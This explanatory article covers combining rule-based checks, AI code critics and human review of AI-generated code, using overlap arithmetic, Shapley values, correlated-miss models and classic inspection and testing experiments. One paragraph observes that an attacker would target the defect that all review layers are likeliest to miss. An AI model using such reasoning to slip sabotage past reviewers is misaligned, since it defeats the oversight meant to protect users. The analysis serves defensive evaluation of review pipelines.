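# Combining automated checks, AI critique and human review to catch failures in AI-produced work

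## What does it mean for one check to add to another?

Organisations that use AI systems to write code or documents, or to operate a computer, usually check the results before relying on them. Many run several checks on the same piece of work, starting with an automated test, then a second AI model that looks for faults, then a person. This approach is older than AI, and engineers call it defence in depth, meaning that a fault has to get past all of several imperfect barriers.

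Combining checks has become more pressing because AI produces work faster than people can read it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported that by October 2025 the company's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. People can't read that much code carefully, so teams have to choose which checks to run and what people should review. The choice depends on what each check finds that the others would miss, so a check can be very good by itself and still add little.

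An artifact is a piece of work to be checked, such as a code change, a proof or a proposed action. A layer is one of a set of checks on the same artifact. Most of the measurements concern software, where the artifact is usually a pull request, a proposed change to a code base that others review before anyone merges it.

### One pull request, three layers

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself, to let customers download their past invoices. The agent writes a few hundred lines of code and prepares a pull request. If the agent is Copilot, which is sold by the code-hosting company GitHub, its work goes through three kinds of check.

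Rule-based checks come first, and each applies a criterion that somebody wrote down beforehand. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), the agent automatically runs the project's tests and its linter, a program that flags suspicious or untidy code, and then a set of security tools. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) describes these security tools. CodeQL, a static analyser (a program that examines code without running it), looks for security vulnerabilities. Another tool checks newly added libraries against a database of security advisories, and a secret scanner looks for keys and access tokens left in the text. A test of the invoice page passes if the page shows the right total for the test's imaginary customer, but it doesn't cover cases that nobody thought to include. In the shop's pull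 request, CodeQL reports that text from the web address goes straight into a database query, which an attacker could exploit.

The model critic is a language model whose task is to find defects in an artifact or to judge whether it is acceptable. Early critics of code usually saw only the diff, the list of lines added and removed. Trębacz and colleagues gave theirs the whole repository and the ability to run code, and found that it then caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A critic's standard is looser than a rule, since it comes from training and from instructions in ordinary language. The OpenAI team wanted theirs to comment only when the comment was likely to be worth a developer's time, and wrote the worth of a comment as

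P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

By that standard, a correct remark about a typo in a private notebook may have negative value. The critic's remark on the invoice change matters more, because it points out that the page never checks whether an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it.

Copilot tries to fix whatever the tools and the critic report before it asks for human review. The person who then reviews the pull request applies a broader standard. GitHub's guide to reviewing AI-generated code tells reviewers to run the functional checks and then ask, "Does this code solve the right problem? Does it follow our conventions?" In its book chapter on code review, Google asks one engineer to confirm that a change does what its author claims and that others can understand it. The owner of that part of the code base considers whether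 the team can maintain it. Google gives comprehension more weight than correctness, partly because automated tools now do some of the correctness checking.

The shop's reviewer knows that the company already has an export module and sees that the agent has written a second one. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that redundant code can build up this way even when the tests pass and the code looks clean. The reviewer would also have noticed the missing ownership check, but an earlier layer had already caught it and the agent had repaired it.

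### Terms and formulas

A defect is anything in an artifact that should have stopped it from being accepted as it stands. The exploitable query and the duplicate module are both defects, though only the query is a bug in the ordinary sense. The basic quantities below use N for the number of defects present.

| Term | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate of A | Share of the defects present that layer A finds when it sees all of them | defects A finds ÷ N |
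| Miss rate of A | The remainder | 1 − catch rate of A |
| Overlap of A and B | Defects that both layers find | defects in both A's finds and B's finds |
| Marginal catch rate of B after A | Share of all defects that B finds and A misses | (defects B finds − overlap) ÷ N |
| False alarms | Reported defects that are not defects, or rejections of acceptable work | all reports − correct reports |
| Precision | Share of a layer's reports that are real defects | correct reports ÷ all reports |

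Machine-learning papers call the catch rate "recall". When several layers are in place, A in the fourth row stands for everything any of them finds. If a layer gives only a verdict, a rejection counts as a "report".

Raising a critic's catch rate tends to lower its precision. A critic that flagged every line would miss nothing, but nobody would read its output. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a lower catch rate in exchange for higher precision, reasoning that developers bypass tools that raise too many false alarms.

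N is hard to determine in these formulas because nobody has a complete list of the defects in a real code base. Every published catch rate is therefore measured against a particular list, usually drawn from the comments that human reviewers left on old pull requests. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests with human annotations. When shown only the diff, the models detected 15 to 31 percent of the issues that people had flagged.

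Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, show how much can be missing from such a list. They extracted 391 issues from the human comments on 200 pull requests. Then they had six language models propose further issues and 80 software engineers check the proposals, which brought the list to 1,505. A tool that found exactly the original 391 issues would score 100 percent on the original list and 26 percent on the expanded one. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, also draw their reference list from more than one source.

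The longer list is also biased, because all five models that Zhang and colleagues scored against it had helped to write it. Those models found 27 to 47 percent of the 1,505 issues when given a change with its title and description but no context retrieved from the rest of the repository. That range is higher than Kumar's 15 to 31 percent, but the models, the pull requests and the lists all differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each.

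A list of issues drawn only from human comments can't show what another layer adds to human review. Human reviewers catch 100 percent of the list by construction, so every other layer's marginal catch rate after them is zero. Kumar's figures can therefore measure only how far a critic reproduces human review. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in one of their tests, where the list held only issues that people had already identified, so the reviewer being tested could get no credit for finding a new one.

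### A hundred defects

An invented example avoids the difficulty because every defect is known. Suppose a batch of pull requests contains 100 defects, and each layer reviews the whole batch. The rule-based checks find 40 defects, the model critic finds 50 and the human reviewer finds 45. These add up to 135, so the layers must have found some of the same defects. Depending on how much their finds overlap, the layers together could have found anywhere from 50 defects to all 100, so we need a full breakdown of which layers found which defects.

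| Found by | Defects |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 12 |
| Critic only | 12 |
| Human only | 13 |
| Rules and critic, not human | 12 |
| Rules and human, not critic | 6 |
| Critic and human, not rules | 16 |
| All three | 10 |
| No layer | 19 |

Together the layers find 81 defects. The other 19 are escaped defects, which pass every layer and are found later or never. Rules and critic overlap in 22 defects (the 12 that only those two find, plus the 10 that all three find). Counted the same way, rules and human overlap in 16, and critic and human in 26.

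When the layers run in sequence, each adds only what the earlier ones missed. In the order rules, critic, human, the rules catch 40. The critic finds 50, but the rules already caught 22 of those, so it adds 28. The human adds the 13 that neither the rules nor the critic finds. Other orders give the same total of 81 but divide it differently among the layers.

| Order | Rules add | Critic adds | Human adds |
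|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, critic, human | 40 | 28 | 13 |
| Rules, human, critic | 40 | 12 | 29 |
| Critic, rules, human | 18 | 50 | 13 |
| Critic, human, rules | 12 | 50 | 19 |
| Human, rules, critic | 24 | 12 | 45 |
| Human, critic, rules | 12 | 24 | 45 |
| Average | 24.3 | 29.3 | 27.3 |

The human reviewer contributes 45 defects in first place and 13 in last place, with the same skill and the same effort. A manager who counts the defects that reviewers report at the end of a pipeline like GitHub's will see 13, and may conclude that the reviewers have become careless. (The arithmetic assumes that a layer finds the same defects wherever it stands, which people may not do once they know that a machine has already looked.)

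The bottom row of the table is the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. For layer i among n layers,

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over all n! possible orders, C is the set of layers ahead of i in that order, and v(C) is the number of defects that the layers in C find together. When the result is a count of defects there is a shortcut: divide each defect equally among the layers that find it. The rules then get 12 + 12/2 + 6/2 + 10/3, or 24.3. Before rounding, the three values sum to 81.

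In *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues applied the method to a similar problem, with programs that solve hard logic puzzles in place of layers. They wanted to know how much each program contributed to what the whole collection could solve. They point out that scoring a program by itself assumes that it joins the collection first, and scoring it by what the collection would lose without it assumes that it joins last. Both scores can mislead. In one track of a 2014 competition, two versions of a solver called Riss each solved 172 of 300 puzzles, but each had a marginal contribution of zero because other solvers in the collection could solve all the same puzzles. In the same track, the solver with the highest Shapley value solved no puzzle that all the others failed to solve.

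### Which number answers which decision

A team deciding whether to drop one layer needs to know how many defects each layer adds when it comes last, which is 12 for the rules, 12 for the critic and 13 for the human. Although the critic has the highest catch rate of the three, dropping it would lose no more defects than dropping the rules. These figures apply only when a single layer is dropped. Dropping both the rules and the critic leaves only the 45 defects the human catches, a loss of 36, which is more than the 24 you get by adding their separate figures.

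GitHub's customers now face a similar decision. In repositories that require approvals, a pull request from GitHub's Copilot agent has needed approval from a person other than the one who asked for the work. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that counts the model critic's approval towards the required number. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths. Where only one approval is required, turning the setting on can remove human review from the sequence. In the invented batch, that would let 13 more defects through. Whether the saving in reviewers' time justifies this depends on what those 13 defects are, and a simple count treats a security hole and a duplicate module alike. A team can instead weight each defect by the harm it would do, and the calculations above still work.

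A team choosing which layer to add needs to know how many defects each option would catch that its existing layers miss. If the team has only human review, the critic and the rules would each catch 24 more defects. The critic finds more in total, 50 compared with 40 for the rules, but the human already catches 26 of the critic's finds and only 16 of the rules'. If the team has only rules, a critic would catch 28 more defects and a human 29.

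The Shapley value is for sharing credit, such as when a company wants to report how much each layer contributes to quality. Fréchette and colleagues note that it is the only measure with four properties that seem fair. The shares add up to the total, a member that never changes the result gets nothing, interchangeable members get equal shares, and if two measures of performance are added together, each member's shares under them are added too. They also say that it shouldn't be used as an automatic rule for choosing members, and the invented batch shows why. If a second critic finds exactly the same 50 defects as the first, the layers still catch 81, but the critics' combined share rises from 29.3 to 35.7, while the shares of the rules and the human fall. A company that set budgets by Shapley value would then spend more on critics without catching any more defects.

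## Why can the catch rates of separate checks not simply be multiplied?

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks can underestimate how many defects they miss together. The calculation uses miss rates because a defect escapes only when every check misses it. In the invented batch of 100 defects, the rule-based checks miss 60 percent and the model critic misses 50 percent. If the critic also missed half of the defects that got past the rules, the two together would miss 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent, but they actually miss 32 percent. For the critic and the human reviewer, multiplying gives 27.5 percent, but the actual figure is 31 percent.

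Multiplying works only if the two checks miss defects independently, meaning that one check missing a defect makes the other no more or less likely to miss it. Keeping the checks apart isn't enough to ensure this, though teams often try it by stopping reviewers from conferring or reading each other's comments. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) showed this with a model in which two checks can work in complete isolation and still tend to miss the same defects.

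### How hard each defect is to find

In the model, whether a method catches a defect depends partly on chance. One reviewer notices that the invoice page never checks who owns an invoice, while another with the same training doesn't. A language model may notice it on one run and miss it on the next. Method A therefore has some probability of missing a particular defect i, written θA(i). If a thousand reviewers of the same kind each looked for defect i, θA(i) would be the share who missed it. The difficulty function of A is the full list of these probabilities, one for each defect.

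A method's miss rate is the average of its difficulty function:

mA = Σ p(i) × θA(i) = E[θA]

Here p(i) is the probability that a randomly picked defect is defect i, and E is the average over defects, weighted by p(i). If all N defects in a batch count equally, p(i) is 1/N.

"Independent" can now mean two things. Misses are independent for a given defect i if the probability that both methods miss it is θA(i) × θB(i). Keeping reviewers apart is a reasonable way to achieve this. Misses are independent for a randomly chosen defect if the probability that both methods miss it is mA × mB. Multiplying two miss rates requires this second kind of independence, which doesn't follow from the first.

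Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, illustrated the difference with two coins that don't affect each other. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability ½(0.4²) + ½(0.6²) = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 that multiplying their overall rates would give. Seeing the first coin land tails makes it a little more likely that the 0.6 condition applies, and so that the second coin will land tails too. In the same way, one reviewer missing a defect is evidence that the defect is hard to find, which makes a second reviewer more likely to miss it. The effect grows with the spread in difficulty. If the chances were 0.1 and 0.9 instead, both coins would land tails 41 percent of the time.

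### Programs that fail together

Eckhardt and Lee wrote about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The case for this method rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then the researchers ran all of them on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including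 two inputs on which eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs.

Some of the shared failures came from the same geometry mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by computing the angle they form at one of the points, but it has to accept both 180 degrees and zero. More than one student forgot the zero case. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities that another group's earlier experiment had exposed, and they didn't think the specification was to blame. They also warned that their result held for one small application and might not apply to others.

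Eckhardt and Lee's theory accounts for this kind of result. In their version, the difficulty function θ(x) gives, for each input x, the share of possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If that share varies from input to input, separately written programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts. The error can be very large when most inputs are easy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every program handles the same 99 percent of inputs correctly, and the average program fails on 0.58 percent of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.37 percent of inputs, about 110 times as often as multiplying would suggest.

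Programs written by AI coding agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original missile specification to agents from five suppliers, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs had made the same mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

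Redundancy still helps when programs share failures. Ron and colleagues let every trio of their programs vote, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Much of that gain comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, trios in Knight and Leveson's data were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some trios were worse than some single programs.

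Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, then considered teams that deliberately work in different ways. Each way of working has its own difficulty function, so the inputs that defeat one team may be easy for another. In principle, the programs could then fail together less often than independence predicts. The 2000 paper applied the same mathematics to checking, with defects in place of inputs and uses of a check in place of programs. It described real gains from diversity as more plausible there, because it is easier to believe that reading code and running it miss different defects than that two teams of programmers make different mistakes.

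### Repeating the same check

Suppose two people use method A separately on the same work. The probability that both miss defect i is θA(i) × θA(i). Averaging over defects gives

P(both miss) = E[θA²] = mA² + Var(θA)

The second step uses the definition of variance, the average squared distance of θA(i) from its mean. The variance is positive unless every defect is equally hard to find, which is unlikely. When it is positive, using a method twice leaves more defects than multiplication predicts.

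Dividing by mA gives mA + Var(θA)/mA, the chance that the second user misses a defect that the first missed. The first user has removed mostly easy defects, so the second has a harder set to find.

A rule-based check that gives the same result every time is the extreme case. It either always or never misses a given defect, so θA(i) is 1 or 0, squaring it changes nothing, and E[θA²] equals mA. Running the same static analyser again on unchanged code therefore catches nothing new, whatever its catch rate. A language model whose output varies between runs can catch some defects on a second run that it missed on the first, but the theorem still applies.

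### Using two different checks

For two different methods the same steps give

P(both miss) = E[θA × θB] = mA × mB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is the average of (θA(i) − mA) × (θB(i) − mB). If the defects that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, the covariance is positive and the pair misses more defects than multiplication predicts. If the defects that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer.

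Suppose two kinds of defect are equally common, and check A misses 20 percent of one kind and 80 percent of the other. If check B has the same weakness, the two together miss 34 percent of all defects. If B has the opposite weakness, they miss 16 percent. In both cases A and B each miss 50 percent of defects overall, so multiplying their miss rates predicts 25 percent.

A manager with time for two checks wants to know whether to use one method twice or each method once. The answer comes from the fact that a square can't be negative. Expanding the average of (θA − θB)² and rearranging gives

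E[θA × θB] = ½(E[θA²] + E[θB²]) − ½E[(θA − θB)²]

The left side is the expected share of failures missed by one use of each method. The first term on the right is the average of the shares missed by two uses of A and by two uses of B, so using each method once never does worse than that average. If the two methods are equally good when repeated, so that E[θA²] = E[θB²], using each once misses fewer failures than using either one twice, unless the difficulty functions are identical. This holds even if the covariance is positive. Littlewood and colleagues measure the diversity of two methods by E[(θA − θB)²].

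Equal miss rates cannot replace the condition about repetition. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of defect. A misses 40 percent of the first kind and 60 percent of the second, while B misses 10 percent of the first and 90 percent of the second. Both miss half overall. Using A twice leaves 26 percent of the defects, but using one of each leaves 29 percent, because B misses nearly all of the kind that A also misses more often.

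A negative covariance doesn't guarantee that mixing checks is best either, because using a strong check twice can catch more failures than pairing it with a weak one that has different strengths. If A misses 10 and 20 percent of the two kinds of failure and B misses 90 and 80 percent, their strengths are opposite, but using A twice leaves 2.5 percent of failures uncaught and using one of each leaves 12.5 percent.

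The result extends to more than two methods. If a team considers three methods interchangeable in every combination and can run five checks, a 2–2–1 split is better than 3–1–1. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a team could bring its methods closer to being interchangeable by adjusting the effort spent on a single use of each, for example by giving testers more time until testing is as effective as reading.

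### Code checking and testing on the railway

Littlewood and colleagues tried the model on an experiment that psychologists had already run. Fieldwork at railway-signalling contractors had suggested that people who read code and people who test it find different faults. But the contractors differed in the difficulty of their work and the skill of their staff, and they didn't apply the two methods independently, so the psychologists simulated both tasks in a laboratory.

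They recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code by reading it and half to test what the program did. After some exclusions, they had results from 27 checkers and 36 testers. Each student examined two simulated signalling programs, each containing eight seeded faults drawn from the fieldwork. The share of checkers who missed a fault estimates θA(i), and the share of testers who missed it estimates θB(i). The figures for pairs come from multiplying these shares for each fault and then averaging the products.

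| Share of faults left | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking once | 0.412 | 0.440 | 0.426 |
| Testing once | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.483 |
| Checking twice | 0.235 | 0.253 | 0.244 |
| Testing twice | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.306 |
| One of each, if independent | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.206 |
| One of each, from the model | 0.199 | 0.179 | 0.189 |
| *Covariance of the difficulty functions* | +0.0040 | −0.0381 | −0.0168 |

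Out of 100 faults, one checker would miss about 43. If misses were independent, a second checker would find 24 of those, but the model's estimate is 18. A tester would find 24 of the 43, more than the second checker, even though testers working alone find fewer faults than checkers do.

A checker paired with a tester catches more faults in Program 2 than they would if their misses were independent, and slightly fewer in Program 1. In Program 2, one group usually caught some faults that the other usually missed. Only 4 of the 27 checkers missed one such fault, but 34 of the 36 testers did, while 22 checkers and only 10 testers missed another. In Program 1, some faults were easy for both groups (no checker and only 5 testers missed one of them), while 12 checkers and 33 testers missed a harder one. Even so, in both programs, a checker and a tester together left fewer faults than two checkers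 or two testers.

Part of the explanation is that checkers and testers tended to miss different faults. Signalling engineers follow a rule to turn a track plan, which shows how trains may move, into machine-readable labels. In the field, they made mistakes both in writing the labels and in checking each other's. Four of the sixteen seeded faults involved these labels. Checkers missed 70 percent of the label faults and 33 percent of the others, whereas testers missed 29 percent of the label faults and 55 percent of the others. This difference is enough to produce the negative covariance in the pooled data.

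The difference between the two programs comes from the six faults in each that were not label faults, since both programs had two label faults. Among those six, the faults that were harder for checkers tended to be harder for testers too in Program 1 (covariance +0.032), but easier for testers in Program 2 (−0.033).

Because a team will rarely see the same individual fault twice, Littlewood and colleagues propose collecting miss rates for classes of fault and using them to predict results on a new program. Here, class averages alone give 0.188 for one of each, close to the 0.189 from the full data. That agreement depends on the two opposite covariances cancelling when the programs are pooled, so it is weak evidence that class averages would predict the result for any single program.

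Multiplying class averages is too optimistic for repeated checks, as the authors point out, because it treats all faults in a class as equally hard to catch. In one of their predictions, for a new program in which half the faults involve labels, this changes which combination looks better. The class averages give 0.192 for testing twice and 0.194 for using one of each method, where lower is better. Applying the same weighting to the sixteen individual faults raises the figure for testing twice to 0.234 but leaves one of each at about 0.195, so mixing the methods is better.

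The experiment has other limits. The participants were students with brief training, not signalling engineers. Sixteen faults are too few to establish whether a small covariance, such as the +0.0040 for Program 1, is positive or negative. Nobody checked the same work twice, so the rows for repeated checks are calculated. Squaring the observed shares also slightly overstates what a repeated check would miss, giving 0.244 where drawing two different checkers from the 27 gives 0.237. The choice of faults biases the comparison in the other direction, because the psychologists used only faults that either method could in principle find. Real programs also contain faults that only reading or only a given set of tests can reveal, and those would probably make the methods look more complementary.

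### When some defects matter more

The railway figures give every fault equal weight, but some faults cause trouble far more often than others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A check that found only those faults would catch a third of the total but barely improve reliability.

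The model can account for defects that cause unequal numbers of failures by changing the weights. The share of all failures that defect i causes replaces p(i), the probability that a random defect is defect i. Every derivation above still holds, but the averages and covariances may change. Suppose that the fault that 12 checkers and 33 testers missed caused half of all failures, and that the other fifteen faults caused equal shares of the rest. One checker and one tester together would then miss 29 percent of the failures, compared with 19 percent of the faults when every fault counts equally.

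An attacker also changes the weights on different defects. In the model, defects arise by chance, which suits honest mistakes. Someone trying to get a harmful change accepted would look for the defect that both checks are most likely to miss. In the railway data that is the same fault, and it would get past one checker and one tester about 41 percent of the time. An average over ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor measure of protection against sabotage, whether or not the covariance is negative.

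### A formula for two layers

A team usually can't estimate a difficulty function, because that takes many separate attempts to find each defect. It can more easily record whether each of two layers caught or missed each defect on a list, with 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The correlation between the two layers' columns of ones and zeros is called φ (phi). It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the layers miss exactly the same defects.

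A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For these columns the covariance is the joint miss rate minus m1·m2, and each standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = m1·m2 + φ·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

The first term is the prediction from multiplying, and the second corrects it. In the railway data, φ is about −0.07 for a checker and a tester, 0.26 for two checkers and 0.29 for two testers. These values are closer to zero than the correlation between the difficulty functions themselves, which is about −0.25 for checking and testing, because chance affects the result of each attempt. Using −0.25 in the formula by mistake would predict that one checker and one tester together miss 14 percent of the faults, when the model gives 19 percent.

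The correction matters most when the layers are good. The table gives the joint miss rate of two layers with equal miss rates.

| Miss rate of each layer | φ = 0 | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 27.5% | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.31% | 0.51% |

Compared with independent layers, a φ of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate by less than a third when each layer misses 50 percent of failures, but thirtyfold when each misses 1 percent. For small miss rates, the joint rate is roughly φ times the miss rate of one layer, so improving both layers helps much less than squaring suggests unless φ also falls. On a set of risky agent actions, Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that multiplication was nearly right for pattern-matching rules combined with one model judge (1.3 percent missed by both, 1.4 predicted)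 but gave far too low a rate for two model judges (5.2 percent missed by both, 1.1 predicted).

A φ measured on one pair of layers can't safely be applied to another pair. Two layers can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone, which caps φ below 1 when their miss rates differ. If one layer misses 10 percent of failures and the other misses 50 percent, φ can't exceed 0.33, and at that value the weaker layer catches nothing the better one misses. If both layers miss 10 percent, a φ of 0.33 still leaves the second layer catching about 60 percent of what the first missed.

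One advantage of the formula over the difficulty functions is that it doesn't assume independence for each given defect. That assumption fails if, for example, two reviewers work from the same mistaken specification, or one reads the other's comments first. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures*, studied the equivalent problem for teams writing separate versions of a program. They point out that correcting a specification error through contact between the teams makes each version less likely to fail, but may also spread one team's view of the problem to the others. Strict isolation is therefore not always the best policy. A φ calculated from recorded misses includes the effects of any such contact and of some defects being harder than others.

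For three or more layers, the pairwise φ values don't determine the joint miss rate. A team can instead treat its existing layers as a single layer and apply the formula to that layer and the new one. In the invented batch, the rules and the critic together miss 32 percent of defects and the human reviewer misses 55 percent. Multiplying those rates gives a predicted 17.6 percent of defects escaping all three, but 19 percent actually escape. The φ between the combined layer and the human reviewer, though only 0.06, accounts for the difference.

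## How much do human inspection and testing catch, alone and together?

A team needs the miss rate of each check before it can predict what two checks will miss together. In controlled experiments, one person checking a short program missed between half and two-thirds of the defects, whether by reading the code or testing it. Researchers have run such experiments since the 1970s using programs whose defects they already know, so the total number of defects is more certain than when catch rates are measured against old review comments.

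### Reading compared with testing

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) recruited 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. They used four short programs containing 34 known defects. Most were the original programmers' own mistakes, and the researchers seeded the rest. Each participant used three methods, each on a different program. Several later experiments copied this design.

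Code readers worked out what each small piece of code did, combined these descriptions into one for the whole program, and compared the result with the specification. Functional testers saw the specification but not the code, and chose inputs to cover each kind of case and the boundaries between them. Structural testers looked at the code and chose inputs to try to run every statement. They got the specification only afterwards, to judge the outputs.

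Among the professionals, readers found 16 percentage points more of a program's defects than testers did on average, and functional testers found 11 points more than structural testers. Readers also found about 1.5 more defects per hour than testers. They did this even though the code had no comments and most of the professionals' experience was with functional testing. In one group of students, readers and functional testers found about the same share of defects, and structural testers found 13 points less. In the other group, the three methods didn't differ reliably.

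*Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) compares the professionals' results with those of three similar experiments, by Hetzel, by Myers, and by Kamsties and Lott.

| Experiment | People | Programs | Known defects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hetzel, 1976 | 39 students and professionals | 3, of 64 to 170 statements | 9, 15 and 25 types of failure | Testers did better than readers |
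| Myers, 1978 | 59 IBM developers | 1, of 63 statements | 15 | No reliable difference; people found about a third |
| Basili and Selby, professionals | 32 | 3, of 147 to 365 lines | 28 | Readers did best; people found about half |
| Kamsties and Lott, 1995, second run | 23 students | 3, of 260 to 282 lines | 36 | No reliable difference in failures noticed; people found about half |

No method is consistently best. *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (Roper, Wood and Miller, 1997) repeated the comparison with 47 students and small C programs. The three methods had broadly similar results, and which one did better depended on the program and its defects. In Hetzel's experiment, the choice of program mattered more than the choice of method, and the best participants did two to three times as well as the worst. A published catch rate for "code review" or "testing" therefore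 depends as much on the people and the programs as on the method.

### Finding a failure and finding its cause

A failure is the wrong behaviour that a defect causes. To catch a defect, a tester has to choose an input that triggers a failure and then notice that the output is wrong. Basili and Selby measured the two steps separately. The testers' inputs exposed about 68 percent of the defects, and the testers noticed about 70 percent of those. Overall, they caught about 48 percent of the defects.

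A test can run a defective statement without exposing the defect. The testers' inputs ran 97 percent of the statements on average, but the percentage a tester reached did not correlate with the share of defects found. In the online shop's pull request, a test in which a customer requests her own invoice could run every line of the invoice page without revealing that she could also request someone else's.

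A reader can find a defect without triggering a failure, but has to realise from the text alone that the program will do something wrong. Once readers spot a defect, they already know where it is. Kamsties and Lott extended the experiment by asking participants to find the cause of each failure as well. Functional testers noticed failures fastest but then spent a long time looking for the causes. Readers were slow to find discrepancies but needed very little extra time to locate the defect. According to Lott and Rombach, the functional testers were still the fastest overall.

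Runeson and Andrews (2003), in *Detection or isolation of defects?*, similarly found that people who designed tests from the code detected more defects than people who inspected it, but that the inspectors located the cause of a larger share of the defects they detected. The testers also took longer, so the two groups didn't differ reliably in defects found per hour.

Defects found by testing take longer to fix than those found by review, partly because someone has to search for the cause. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, averaged published figures and found that fixing a defect took 2.7 staff-hours after a code review, 3.5 after unit testing (testing one component by itself) and 8.4 after testing the whole system. These averages come from different projects, so some of the gap may reflect harder defects rather than longer searches.

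Readers also judged their own results more accurately. When Basili and Selby asked the professionals what share of the defects they had found, the readers' estimates correlated strongly with their actual results (0.79), while the functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their actual results. A tester who sees only correct outputs can't easily tell whether the program is sound or the inputs were too easy.

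### Which defects each method finds

Wagner lists miss rates by kind of defect from Basili and Selby's data. Converted to catch rates, they are:

| Kind of defect | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation (a wrong starting value) | 65% | 75% | 46% |
| Control (the program takes a wrong path) | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Computation (a wrong calculation) | 71% | 64% | 59% |
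| Interface (a wrong assumption about another part of the program) | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Data (misuse of a data structure) | 21% | 28% | 27% |

Readers were reliably better than both groups of testers at finding interface defects, and functional testers were reliably better than readers and structural testers at finding control defects. Basili and Selby suggest that readers did well on interfaces because their method made them combine the functions of separate modules. Structural testers had particular trouble with missing code. In one program with defects of this kind, 44 percent of them found none, probably because they chose inputs to run the statements that were there.

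These rates give a rough estimate of what two people would miss together. Suppose a program has equal numbers of interface and control defects, and two people miss defects independently within each kind. Two readers would miss 31 percent, two functional testers 30 percent, and one of each 28 percent. The advantage of mixing methods is probably larger than this small difference, because averages for whole classes of defect overstate the benefit of repeating the same check.

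Roper and colleagues found that the three methods were consistently much more effective in combination than alone. A second check of any kind usually catches something, so this finding doesn't by itself show that a team should mix methods. It is more useful to compare a mix of methods with the same method used twice. In the railway experiment, one checker and one tester left fewer faults than two checkers or two testers.

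### How wide the range is

Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) reviewed ten experiments and two case studies in *What do we know about Defect Detection Methods?* and found the results often inconclusive. They still recommend inspection for requirements and designs, and testing for code. They say the methods "might be complementary", which is more cautious than Roper and colleagues' conclusion.

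The wider literature varies even more. Wagner drew on 68 papers and reported these catch rates:

| Method | Lowest | Mean | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | 33% | 53% | 49% | 88% |
| Structural testing | 17% | 55% | 57% | 89% |
| All testing | 7% | 50% | 47% | 89% |
| Inspection | 8.5% | 34% | 30% | 93% |

The averages make testing look better than inspection, but they don't compare the two on the same work. Wagner's inspection studies cover documents as well as code, and he gives a single experiment the same weight as an average over many projects. In Basili and Selby's study, professionals used both methods on the same programs and did better by reading the code. Inspection results ranged from 8.5 to 93 percent, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular team.

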